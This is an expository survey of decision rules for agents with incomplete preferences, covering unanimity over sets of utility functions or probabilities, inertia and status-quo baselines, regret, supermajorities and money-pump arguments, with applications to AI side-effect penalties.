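Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for studying learning and intelligence. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent scores an action under each hypothesis by its lowest expected value within that set, then averages these scores using the probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses. If one hypothesis predicts that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does, it lowers every action's average equally and doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead pooled every distribution into one set and applied the worst-case rule, all actions would tie at the meteor's score. Both methods rank every pair of actions, whereas unanimity can leave a pair unranked. People discussing infra-Bayesianism on forums sometimes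 overlook this difference when they equate a committee of utility functions with Knightian uncertainty about the goal and assume that such an agent maximizes its worst case.

### Undominated options, E-admissible options and regret

An available option is *undominated* if no other available option is unanimously better. In the example, a, b and c are all undominated. This condition is easier to meet than being unanimously better than the status quo, which c is not. An agent allowed to choose any undominated option could therefore choose c, but an agent following the inertia rule could not.

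The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, *E-admissibility*, for choosing with a set of probability distributions. An option passes if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. With a set of utility functions, an option passes if it is best on at least one of them. Option c is best on *u* and b is best on *v*, so a fails if the set contains only those two functions. But a passes if the set also contains their weighted averages, because with 36 percent of the weight on *u*, a scores 2.08, b 2 and c 1.88. Adding weighted averages to a set never changes the unanimity rankings, so two sets that express the same preferences can have different E-admissible options.

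Some undominated options fail the test even when the set includes every average. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. Four of the available bets are:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
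| Heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| Tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

No bet in the table is better than another at both ends of the range, so all four are undominated. The tails bet is best when the probability of heads is below 40 percent, the mixed bet is best between 40 percent and two-thirds, and the heads bet is best above that. The sure bet is never best, but the worst-case rule picks it.

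The agent can do better than that choice by randomizing. If it takes the tails bet with a probability of 20 percent and the mixed bet otherwise, it expects 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, compared with the sure 2.35. Troffaes shows that when an agent can randomize freely, the undominated options and the E-admissible ones are the same, provided it first discards any option that another matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one. They are also the same when there are only two options.

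Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, proves a similar result for utility functions. It requires a compact and convex set in which every function gives a strictly higher score to any option the agent strictly prefers. If a set meets only the weaker conditions of Dubra and colleagues, Levi's test can pass an option that is unanimously worse than another. For example, a variant of c that scores 7 on *u* and −2 on *v* ties with c for the highest score on *u*, so it passes the test even though c is unanimously better.

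Another rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a function is how far it falls short of the best available score on that function. In the original example, the best scores are 7 on *u* and 2 on *v*. The largest regret is 3 for a, 5 for b and 3 for c, so a and c tie. Adding a constant to a function doesn't affect regret, but changing the function's unit can change the choice. If we multiply *v* by 10, the largest regrets become 10, 5 and 30, and the rule picks b.

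Regret also depends on which other options are available. Without c, the largest regret is 1 for a and 2 for b, so the rule picks a. Adding an option that scores −10 on *u* and 6 on *v* raises the largest regrets to 5 for a and 4 for b, so the rule switches to b, even though it does not pick the new option, whose largest regret is 14. Under unanimity, whether a is better than b never depends on the other options.

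### How caution turns unanimity into the worst-case rule

A theorem connects the two rules. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes a policymaker who knows her utility function but not the probabilities, and who ranks her options in two ways. Her *objective* ranking contains the judgements she could justify to any reasonable person. Her *subjective* ranking, which guides her choices, contains the judgements that nobody could convince her were wrong.

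The axioms are as follows. A *constant* act is one whose outcome does not depend on the unknown state of the world.

- Both rankings are transitive and continuous, and neither treats all acts as equally good. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- The objective ranking compares every pair of constant acts and satisfies independence.
- The subjective ranking compares every pair of acts. It satisfies independence only for mixtures with a constant act.
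- *Consistency*: if *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution*: if *g* is not objectively at least as good as a constant act *f*, then *f* is subjectively at least as good as *g*.

These axioms hold if and only if one utility function and one closed, convex set of probabilities generate both rankings. The objective ranking follows unanimity over the set, as in Bewley's theory, and the subjective ranking follows the worst-case rule over the same set, so the worst-case rule is a completion of unanimity.

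For example, the bet in the previous section whose expected value lies between −0.2 and 0.4 might be worse than a certain loss of 0.1. She therefore can't justify the bet to everyone, and caution requires her to count the certain loss as at least as good. The same argument applies to every certain loss smaller than 0.2. But the bet is objectively better than any certain loss above 0.2, such as 0.3, so consistency requires her to count the bet as at least as good as those losses. She can meet both requirements only by valuing the bet at −0.2, its lowest expected value.

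Independence has to be weaker in the subjective ranking because hedging can be valuable. Suppose one act has a payoff of 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another has the reverse, and the policymaker knows nothing about how likely each state is. She may rank the acts equally because she has no reason to choose either. Full independence would then require her to rank an even mixture of the two equally with them, but she may prefer the mixture because its expected payoff is 0.5 in either state.

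This theorem depends heavily on the caution axiom. Without it, the subjective ranking could follow the worst-case rule over a smaller set of probabilities. If the policymaker also wanted her subjective ranking to satisfy full independence, she could pick one distribution from the set and maximize expected utility. Both approaches respect every unanimous judgement. Gilboa and colleagues call caution "quite extreme". When nothing is known about the probabilities, it requires preferring a certain 0 to an act that pays 1 in every state except one and loses a tiny amount there.

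They also compare their two rankings to criminal and civil law. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if it can't, the verdict defaults to not guilty. The inertia rule resembles this default. The subjective ranking resembles a civil court, which has no such default and must still decide between the parties.

Combining the rules can also lead to regret. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) studies experts who follow unanimity when they agree and the worst-case rule when they don't. In a climate example, the experts agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a one-third chance of being low, but know nothing about how the remaining two-thirds divides between medium and high. Suppose policy *f* works if sensitivity is low or high, and policy *g* works if it is medium or high.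 Policy *g* has a two-thirds chance of working, but *f*'s chance could be as low as one-third, so the experts choose *g*.

They then learn whether sensitivity is high. Both policies work if it is, but if it isn't, *f* has at least a one-third chance of working and *g* may have none, so they wish they had chosen *f*. Bastianello and colleagues solve the problem by adding experts whose probabilities recombine the original ones in certain ways. Each new expert has a veto, so unanimity then ranks fewer pairs. Unanimity on its own doesn't have this problem if each expert updates by Bayes' rule.

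### Caution with several utility functions

The theorem does not carry over directly to a set of utility functions. Its axioms require the objective ranking to compare every pair of constant acts, and Gilboa and colleagues note that this excludes indecision about tastes. But *u* and *v* may rank a and b differently even when both outcomes are certain, and caution, which favours certain options over uncertain ones, then gives no way to choose between them.

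Applying caution anyway has strange results. Neither a nor b is unanimously at least as good as the other, so the axiom makes each subjectively at least as good as the other, and therefore equally good. If a is improved so that it scores 4.5 and 1.5, it is still unranked against b, so the improved version and b are also equally good. By transitivity, the improved version is then equally good as the original a, although both functions rank it higher. A common stricter form of the axiom, which requires a strict preference for the constant act, leads to a contradiction, because a would have to be better than b and b better than a.

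*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) avoids the difficulty by considering only gambles over money. Every utility function in the set assigns more utility to more money, so they all rank guaranteed amounts in the same way. For each function, the paper finds a gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that is as good as the gamble. If a person thinks that an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth between $3,500 and $4,500, the cautious rule values it at $3,500.

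They prove that this is the only cautious completion of unanimity over such a set. The rule also solves the problem of scale, because rescaling a utility function does not change its certainty equivalents. But like the worst-case rule for beliefs, it does not satisfy full independence. In one of their examples with two utility functions, the agent values an 80 percent chance of $4,000 at about $2,904, so it prefers a certain $3,000. When both chances are a quarter as large, it values a 20 percent chance of $4,000 at about $535 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000 at about $530, so its preference reverses. Many people choose this way in experiments, although this violates expected utility theory. Unanimity over the same two functions leaves both pairs unranked.

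The same economists extend the rule to other goods in *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022). In their example, a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. Measuring changes from what she already has, she will pay at most $1 for a mug and sell one for at least $2, which are the same prices that unanimity gives.

But the rule depends on measuring everything in money. Suppose this person must choose between a mug and $1.50. In money, the mug's lowest value is $1, so she takes the cash. In mugs, $1.50 is worth either 1.5 mugs or 0.75 of a mug. The lower value is less than one mug, so she takes the mug. The rule favours whichever good is used as the measure. Money is a natural choice for a consumer, but an AI whose utility functions weigh liberty and safety differently may have no such measure. The designer would have to choose one, and that choice could determine what the AI does.

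### Looser forms of unanimity

A designer who finds the veto too strict might allow small losses on each function. Nakamura studies a rule of this kind for beliefs, in which a less plausible probability distribution blocks a change only if the expected loss is large enough. In the example, with a tolerance of 1 on *v*, the agent could move from the status quo to c, and then from c to an option that scores 8 and −2, since that loses only one more unit. It could not move there directly from the status quo, because the loss would be 2, so the rule is not transitive. Nakamura notes that rules in this family are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's. The tolerance would also depend on the unit of *v*.

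An even looser rule counts one option as at least as good as another if any one utility function in the set ranks it that way. Economists call the resulting preferences *justifiable*. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast them with Bewley's preferences, which are transitive but usually incomplete. Justifiable preferences are complete but usually not transitive. In the example, c is at least as good as b on *u*, and the status quo is at least as good as c on *v*, but the status quo is worse than b on both functions. An agent willing to make any justifiable swap could therefore go from b to c and then back to the status quo, ending up unanimously worse off.

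Nakamura and Yanagita also study rules between these extremes. Their rules can be described using several advisers, each with a set of probability distributions. A judgement passes the first test if some adviser supports it on every distribution in that adviser's set, and the second if every adviser supports it on at least one distribution in their own set. They prove that, within a broad family of preferences, the complete ones are those that can be represented as accepting judgements that pass either test. The other axiom they study, a weak form of transitivity, requires that if one constant act is at least as good as some uncertain act, and that uncertain act is at least as good as another constant act, then the first constant act is at least as good as the second. Preferences satisfy this axiom if they can be represented as accepting only judgements that pass both tests.

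A designer could apply both tests to groups of utility functions without choosing a common unit, because each test only checks whether one score is at least as high as another on the same function. But to satisfy both axioms, Nakamura and Yanagita's rule averages the margins by which the option passes or fails the two tests. If utility functions replace probabilities, those margins could be in different units, and the designer would again need an exchange rate.

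## The status quo: when the agent keeps things as they are

Unanimity leaves many pairs of options unranked, but an agent facing such a pair still has to do something. It can't safely treat the two options as interchangeable, because it could then swap b for c and then c for the original status quo, as in the earlier example, and end up worse off on both utility functions.

### Bewley's inertia rule

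Bewley's inertia rule prevents this, because an agent whose status quo is b keeps b when offered c. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, similarly explains that Bewley added inertia because people with incomplete preferences can otherwise make a series of decisions that are inconsistent with each other. The paper also describes inertia as a form of caution, since someone who can't tell whether a change would help has little reason to make it.

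As long as the agent's probabilities and utility functions stay the same, each change it accepts leaves its score on every function at least as high as before, so no series of accepted changes can lower any of these scores.

The Reserve Bank paper notes that the rule still leaves open which of several better options to take. It also notes that two gambles can each be unranked against the status quo while a mixture of them is better than it. Suppose the status quo scores 0 on both functions, and the agent can choose c, which scores 7 and −1, or another option that scores −1 and 7. The agent refuses both. But a coin toss between them has an expected score of 3 on each function, so the agent accepts the toss. If the coin then lands on c and the agent applies the rule again, it will refuse c. It can gain from the toss only by committing in advance to accept the result.

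### Status quo bias in people's choices

Bewley starts with gaps in a person's preferences and adds inertia. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, instead assumes that people favour what they already have and derives the gaps from that. Studies of pension plans, electricity services and car insurance have found this tendency.

In his model, a person has a complete ranking of the options for each possible status quo, and another for when there is none. Under the main axiom, if she would switch from *f* to *g* when *f* is her status quo, or finds *g* at least as good as *f* when she has no status quo, then she must strictly prefer *g* to *f* once *g* is her status quo. Another axiom limits this bias. If two options both beat the status quo, the status quo doesn't affect how she ranks them. For example, if her default dinner is pet food, that doesn't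 affect her choice between a French and an Italian restaurant.

With suitable versions of the standard axioms, these assumptions imply that she acts as if she had one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and leaves the status quo only for an act that is better under every distribution in the set. Bewley's rule can therefore be derived from a pattern in people's choices without assuming that their preferences are incomplete. Ortoleva adapted his main axioms from a 2005 model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok, which is closer to the AI proposal because the person requires unanimity over a set of utility functions instead.

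Ortoleva's theorem also gives a rule for choosing among several options that beat the status quo. The person ranks them as she would without a status quo, which in one version of the model means using a single probability distribution from inside the set. The equivalent for a utility set is a weighted average of its functions. In the earlier example, an agent with equal weights and no status quo picks c. If the status quo scores 0 on both functions, c is ineligible, and the agent picks a, which has the next highest average.

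Some experimental evidence supports the model as a description of how people choose. Ortoleva cites a 2006 study by Roca and colleagues, who gave people one of the options in a choice like Ellsberg's and then offered to exchange it for the other. People tended to keep what they had, even when it was a bet with unknown odds and they could exchange it for one with known odds. Bewley's rule predicts this, but the worst-case rule does not.

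In *Rational Status Quo*, Gilboa and Wang (2018) ask when sticking with the status quo could be a sensible response to evidence. Their decision maker has several theories, one of which implies that the status quo is best. She keeps the status quo as long as no other theory makes the events she has observed more likely.

Suppose she is deciding whether to emigrate. The theory that favours staying gives a 10 percent chance of a hate crime in her town each month, and a rival theory gives 30 percent. If hate crimes occur in one of the next ten months, the first theory fits about three times better, so she stays. If they occur in three of the ten, the rival fits more than four times better, so she leaves. An extended version of the model requires the rival theory to fit better by some margin before she leaves.

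Adding a probability distribution to Bewley's model can only make a person more likely to keep the status quo, because the new distribution may block a change. But adding a theory to Gilboa and Wang's model can only make her more likely to abandon it, because the new theory may fit the evidence better than the one that supports the status quo. Their model suits cases where evidence supports the agent's default. For example, a new employee may learn from the default pension contribution what most people like her have chosen.

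### The order of offers

The inertia rule makes the result depend on the order in which options arrive. Suppose the agent starts with a score of 0 on both utility functions, *u* and *v*. If it is first offered option *a*, which scores 4 on *u* and 1 on *v*, it accepts. If it is then offered option *b*, which scores 2 on both, it refuses because its score on *u* would fall from 4 to 2. If *b* had come first, the agent would have accepted it and then refused *a*, because its score on *v* would have fallen from 2 to 1.

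A small early gain can also block a large later one. If the first offer scores 0.5 on *u* and 1.5 on *v*, the agent accepts it and then has to refuse *a*, giving up 3.5 on *u* to protect 0.5 on *v*. Anyone who controls the order of the offers can therefore influence which option the agent ends up with, without changing its goal. When an AI generates its own options, the order may depend on an arbitrary detail of its search algorithm.

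One response is to compare every offer with the original status quo, even after the agent has moved. The agent could then switch freely between a and b, since both beat the original status quo's scores of 0 and 0. But it could also move from a to an option that scores 1 and 0.5, which is worse than a on both functions. Updating the status quo after each move prevents such losses but makes the outcome depend on the order of the offers. Collecting the options before choosing helps when they are all available at once, but an agent often has to accept or refuse one before it knows what will come next. Refusing b after accepting a is no loss in itself, since neither is better, but it is disputed whether a long series of refusals would waste gains.

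### What is the status quo for an AI?

A consumer's status quo is usually what she owns. It is less clear what an AI's should be, and researchers have faced much the same question in work on side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods that give an agent

reward for its task − λ × (distance from a baseline),

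where λ sets the size of the penalty. They mention an argument for such penalties from earlier work. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so penalizing large changes roughly approximates what they want. The unanimity rule compares utilities instead of distances, and a large reward cannot outweigh its veto, but it needs a baseline too.

Suppose an agent is already driving a car at 100 kilometres an hour. It has two utility functions, one that gives more weight to arriving on time and one that gives more weight to avoiding risk.

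| What the car does | Punctuality | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or braking | −100 | −100 |
| Keep to its lane | 8 | 6 |
| Pull over and stop | 2 | 7 |
| Speed through a school street | 12 | −20 |

If the status quo is the present state, an agent driving a fast-moving car would be comparing its real options with an impossible one, because no available action preserves both the car's speed and its position on the road.

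Even when an agent can preserve the present state, it may do so by interfering with other people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. When it is penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state, it also takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer's eating it couldn't be undone.

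**Doing nothing from now on.** Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this may be fine for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car on a highway. In the table, doing nothing scores −100 on both functions, so every other option beats it and the veto blocks almost nothing. None of the three remaining options is unanimously better than another, so the agent may speed through the school street. A terrible status quo makes the agent permissive, though a designer might expect an inertia rule to do the opposite.

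A variant defines the status quo as the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This doesn't help if the agent took over a moving car from a human driver. It can also lead an agent to undo its own work. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, and the agent is penalized for any difference from that outcome.

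An agent with a utility set would leave a vase alone if every function favoured an intact vase. But suppose it builds a footbridge with unanimous approval, and new evidence then makes the bridge score slightly lower than no bridge on one function. If the status quo is a world in which the agent never acted, the bridge no longer has unanimous approval, which gives the agent a reason to demolish it. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that an agent with this baseline would reverse its earlier actions without considering the harm this might do. If the status quo is instead the agent doing nothing from now on, it includes the bridge, and demolition needs unanimous approval.

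An agent that uses this baseline should judge whole plans instead of single steps. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door and then doing nothing breaks the vase and gets no shopping done, so an agent that judges one step at a time would never open it. An agent that judges whole plans can accept the plan to open the door, close it and go to the shop.

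**A default policy.** A designer can instead specify what the agent does when nothing is unanimously better. Keeping to the lane and pulling over are unranked against each other, so the car drives on if the default is to keep to the lane and stops if the default is to pull over. Either default rules out the school street. The designer's choice between two reasonable defaults thus settles a question on which the utility functions disagree.

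Regulators have begun to specify defaults of this kind. UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a United Nations forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the company Autocrypt, if a system depends on a person to take over and that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, called a "mitigated risk condition".

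But stopping can be unsafe. On November 17, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks. If it had stayed stopped by default, it would have remained on the tracks.

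A default policy therefore has to respond to circumstances. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design safe policies for tasks that need continuous control, but they say this can take a long time and isn't always feasible, and they regard finding safe baselines for these tasks as an open problem. If the agent can safely wait for an answer, a designer could also have it ask a person by default.

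The most workable definition of the status quo is the probability distribution over whole futures that would result if the agent followed its default policy from now on. Each utility function can score that distribution like any other option. The default policy could be to do nothing, which is suitable for some agents but would be disastrous for others.

### How often will the functions agree?

If a random change has an even chance of scoring above the status quo on each of *k* utility functions, and the results are independent, the chance that it scores above the status quo on all of them is 1/2^*k*. That is 1/1024 for ten functions and less than one in a million for twenty.

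Functions that represent the same person's values, or similar people's, will usually agree more often than that. If the gains are jointly normal with a mean of zero, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all *k* gains are positive is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1/11 for ten functions. The gain on function *i* can be modelled as *X*ᵢ − *X*₀, where *X*₀ to *X*ₖ are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Any two of these gains have a correlation of 0.5 because they share *X*₀. All the gains are positive exactly when *X*₀ is the smallest of the *k* + 1 draws, and each draw is equally likely to be the smallest.

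| Functions | Chance if independent | Chance if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/21 |

Conflict between the functions has the opposite effect. With ten functions, the lowest correlation that all pairs can share is −1/9. At that correlation, the gains, in suitable units, always sum to zero, so any gain on one function requires a loss on another and no alternative to the status quo ever passes.

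If an agent searches through 1,000 independent changes, each with a 1/1024 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62 percent. But each extra independent function doubles the number of changes the agent must search for the same chance. If ten functions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, searching ten changes is enough for a 61 percent chance.

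These figures depend on how good the status quo is. If life is well arranged and a random change has a 10 percent chance of scoring higher on each of ten independent functions, the chance that it scores higher on all ten is one in ten billion. If the status quo is so bad that the chance for each function is 90 percent, about 35 percent of changes pass.

Random changes are also a pessimistic model of what a capable agent would propose, because the agent could combine changes so that each makes up for the other's losses. Option c and its mirror image each fail alone, but if the agent can make both changes and their effects add up, together they score 6 on each function. However, a change that passes may bring only a tiny gain.

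An agent can also stay with the status quo because it can't fully evaluate the alternative. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models a person who can fully evaluate an option only if it has at most *N* distinct payoffs. The person uses simpler options to set bounds on the value of a more complicated one. Suppose *N* is 2 and an option pays 10, 6 or 1 with equal probability. The best simple option that never pays more is worth about 4.3, and the worst simple option that never pays less is worth 7. The complicated option is worth about 5.7, but the person can't rank it against a certain 5, which lies between those bounds. If the certain 5 is the status quo, the inertia rule keeps the person there.

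### The paralysis objection

Philosophers and charity researchers call an extreme version of this problem *cluelessness*. A donor can estimate how many lives malaria nets will save over the next few years. But the nets will also affect population, politics and economic growth for centuries, and the good or harm from these effects might far outweigh the lives saved. If the donor represents her uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, donating may have the higher expected value under some of them, and keeping the money may have the higher expected value under others. Unanimity then leaves the two options unranked, and the same could be true of almost anything else she might do.

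In that debate, unanimity usually lets the donor choose either of two unranked options. An agent that also follows the inertia rule can't choose freely between them, so it could be unable to act.

Critics object that a single outlying member of the set has too much power. If a change's expected value ranges from −0.001 to 1,000,000 across the set, weak evidence that raised the lower end to 0.001 would turn a veto into approval, while evidence that doubled the upper end would make no difference. Nobody knows exactly which members belong in the set, so the decision may depend on an arbitrary choice of which to include.

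Defenders reply that each member of the set represents one acceptable way of filling gaps in the evidence, not a voter, so it doesn't matter how many members favour an option, or by how much. This reply is strongest when the set includes every acceptable view and nothing else. It is weaker for a set of ten trained models, since one may be an outlier only because its training went badly.

An AI with several utility functions and one probability distribution avoids much of the cluelessness problem. If it considers remote effects equally likely to be good or bad by the same amounts, they cancel out in each function's expected score, and its choice depends on the predictable effects. An agent that pairs each function with many distributions cannot rely on this cancellation. Penalties based on distance can cause paralysis even with a single distribution. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic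 environments, ordinary movements can eventually change the weather, so a penalty large enough to prevent harm may also stop the agent from acting.

### Smaller sets for lower stakes

In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016), a person has nested sets of probability distributions and uses a larger set when more is at stake. She requires unanimity only over the set she uses for that choice.

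In Hill's example, an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions, and nine of 15 draws have been black. One bet wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white. Another multiplies both amounts by 100,000. Both have a positive expected value if the chance of black is above 40 percent. Suppose a person considers chances between 45 and 75 percent when the stakes are low, and between 30 and 85 percent when they are high. She accepts the small bet but cannot rank the large one against not betting. Hill thinks this is reasonable, although it violates the usual independence axiom.

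Hill's theory also weakens transitivity. The person may prefer one small bet to none, two to one, and so on up to 100,000, without preferring 100,000 bets to none. The axioms rule out preference cycles, so 100,000 bets and none are left unranked. But an agent that updates its status quo after each purchase could end up with all 100,000 bets, even though it would have refused them if offered all at once.

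The right measure of stakes can prevent this. If stakes are measured by the largest difference between the two options' payoffs, each purchase counts as minor. If they are measured by the worst possible payoff, the stakes rise with each purchase, and the agent eventually stops buying.

Another difficulty arises when the agent has no status quo and must choose. Hill considers a rule that judges options by their worst expected value over a set of probabilities, using a wider set when the stakes are higher. Suppose a person can choose a certain 500, a gamble that pays 4,100 or loses 2,000, or a gamble that pays 1,000 or nothing. Her best guess is that each gamble has a 60 percent chance of its better payoff, but she considers 40 to 80 percent when she could lose 2,000. She then prefers the certain 500 to the first gamble, whose worst expected value is 440, and the first gamble to the second,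 whose worst expected value is 400. But when she compares the second gamble with the certain 500, no loss is possible, so she uses her best guess, values the gamble at 600, and prefers it. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. Hill shows that transitivity requires attaching the stakes to each option instead of to each pair.

Hill's sets contain probabilities, and he assumes people are sure of their utilities. A designer could nest sets of utility functions in the same way, with a few functions for routine decisions and more for important ones. She would have to decide which function measures the stakes. An agent that mistook a dangerous action for a routine one would check it against too few functions.

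### Supermajorities

A designer could instead let a change pass if most of the functions favour it. If each of ten functions independently has an even chance of approving a change, the chance that at least eight approve is 56/1024, or about 5.5 percent. That is 56 times the chance that all ten approve.

A series of approved changes can leave the agent worse off on every function, for example when each change needs the approval of two functions out of three.

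| Step | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After change 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| After change 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| After change 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Each change raises two of the scores, but after three changes every score is 0.3 lower than at the start. The same problem can occur if a change must raise the scores from nine functions out of ten, though the shortest such series is longer.

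Under a supermajority rule, adding copies of a function also adds votes, whereas under unanimity it changes nothing. If a designer includes three models that share an error, that error counts three times. In the railway example, a two-thirds rule would approve the crash if two of the three functions overrated it, even though the third was correct.

### A second criterion

The third remedy is to keep unanimity but add a criterion for choosing among undominated options. If the agent applies the criterion only to options that beat the status quo, as in Ortoleva's model, it loses very little of unanimity's protection. The criterion could be a weighted average, which needs an exchange rate between the functions, but even a badly chosen rate can't make the agent accept an option that scores below the status quo on any of them. This remedy settles the choice between a and b, but it doesn't reduce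 paralysis, because the agent still keeps the status quo when no option beats it.

Applying the criterion to all undominated options would end the paralysis, but it would also remove the veto. If the criterion is an average with fixed positive weights, the option with the highest average is always undominated, so checking for unanimity first never changes the choice. The agent behaves as if that average were its only utility function. In the earlier example, it moves from the status quo to c.

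Some participants in the cluelessness debate have explored a rule that compares options by the midpoint of each one's range of expected values. This rule is less sensitive than unanimity to small changes at the edge of the set, but it violates independence. Suppose option A scores 3, 0 and 0 on three functions, and option B scores 1 on each. The midpoints are 1.5 and 1, so the agent chooses A. Now suppose an event that will happen whatever the agent does adds 0, −5 and 5 to the scores of both options. A's scores become 3, −5 and 5, with a midpoint of 0, and B's become 1, −4 and 6, with a midpoint of 1. The agent now chooses B, although the difference between the options has not changed on any function.

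## Whether an agent with unranked options throws away gains

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that an agent with unranked options will end up worse off than it had to be. It might accept a series of trades that lowers its score on every utility function, or refuse a series that would have raised every score. The inertia rule prevents the first mistake but can cause the second.

### The money pump

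A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off than not trading. The standard money pump against unranked options uses three options: A+, which is better than A, and B, which is unranked against both. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces it to a 1997 suggestion by Ruth Chang. The desserts discussed earlier fit this pattern, since the pie with a little cream scores 5.5 and 3.5, the plain pie 5 and 3, and the sorbet 3 and 5. An agent that swaps the pie with cream for the sorbet, and then the sorbet for the plain pie, has lost half a point on each function.

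The argument from this example to completeness has five premises:

1. An agent with unranked options has three options that fit this pattern.
2. It may choose either of two unranked options.
3. Its choice in the second trade depends only on the options then available, not on what it has already given up.
4. It knows in advance which trades are coming, so it can't blame ignorance.
5. A competent agent would never give up for nothing something it could have kept.

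If all five premises are true, a competent agent has no unranked options. Premise 2 is false for an agent that follows the inertia rule. Swapping the pie with cream for the sorbet would lower the first function's score from 5.5 to 3, so the agent refuses the money pump's first trade.

Thornley denies premise 3. He also points out that the agent's preferences allow both trades but require neither, so it can avoid the loss without violating any preference. Johan Gustafsson defends the argument for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and argues against avoiding losses by sticking to an earlier plan. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if the one for completeness fails.

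### Refused gains

Suppose the agent starts with the plain pie. Someone offers to swap the pie for the sorbet, and would then swap the sorbet for the pie with cream. The agent keeps the plain pie because the sorbet would lower its score on the first function from 5 to 3. Accepting both trades would have raised its score by half a point on each function.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that there is nothing inherently wrong with preferences like these. He described a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only when both members agree. One cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, yet no single utility function over toppings describes its choices. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number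 of known outcomes. He left gambles for later work, although Dubra and colleagues had already proved a similar result for gambles.

John Wentworth thought that markets behave like these committees. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reconstructs a debate with him about this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Two traders, Alice and Bob, own peppers and mushrooms, and Alice cares more about peppers. If she has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she would give up 10,000 mushrooms for 25,000 more peppers. Bob would reject the same trade from the same holdings. The market's response to an offer therefore depends on who owns the goods as well as on the total amounts.

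Wentworth's next example is a pair of trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although together they would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob no worse off. Soares replies that competent traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper so that each gained one. Wentworth notes that this requires a transfer outside the market, but he calls the reply "something of an update".

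### The pizza contract

In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell reversed the 2019 conclusion. Their example is a committee with two members, John and David, whose scores for three pizzas are:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee doesn't rank anchovy against either topping. David vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and John vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

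Suppose they don't yet know which pizza they will start with, but there is a 60 percent chance of mushroom and a 40 percent chance of anchovy. If they start with mushroom, their only offer will be anchovy. If they start with anchovy, their only offer will be pepperoni. Before they find out, they sign a contract to accept pepperoni if it is offered, and to accept anchovy with a probability of two-thirds.

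The contract moves 40 percentage points of probability from anchovy to pepperoni and 60 × 2/3 = 40 points from mushroom to anchovy. The chance of anchovy therefore stays at 40 percent, and the net effect is to move 40 points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members want.

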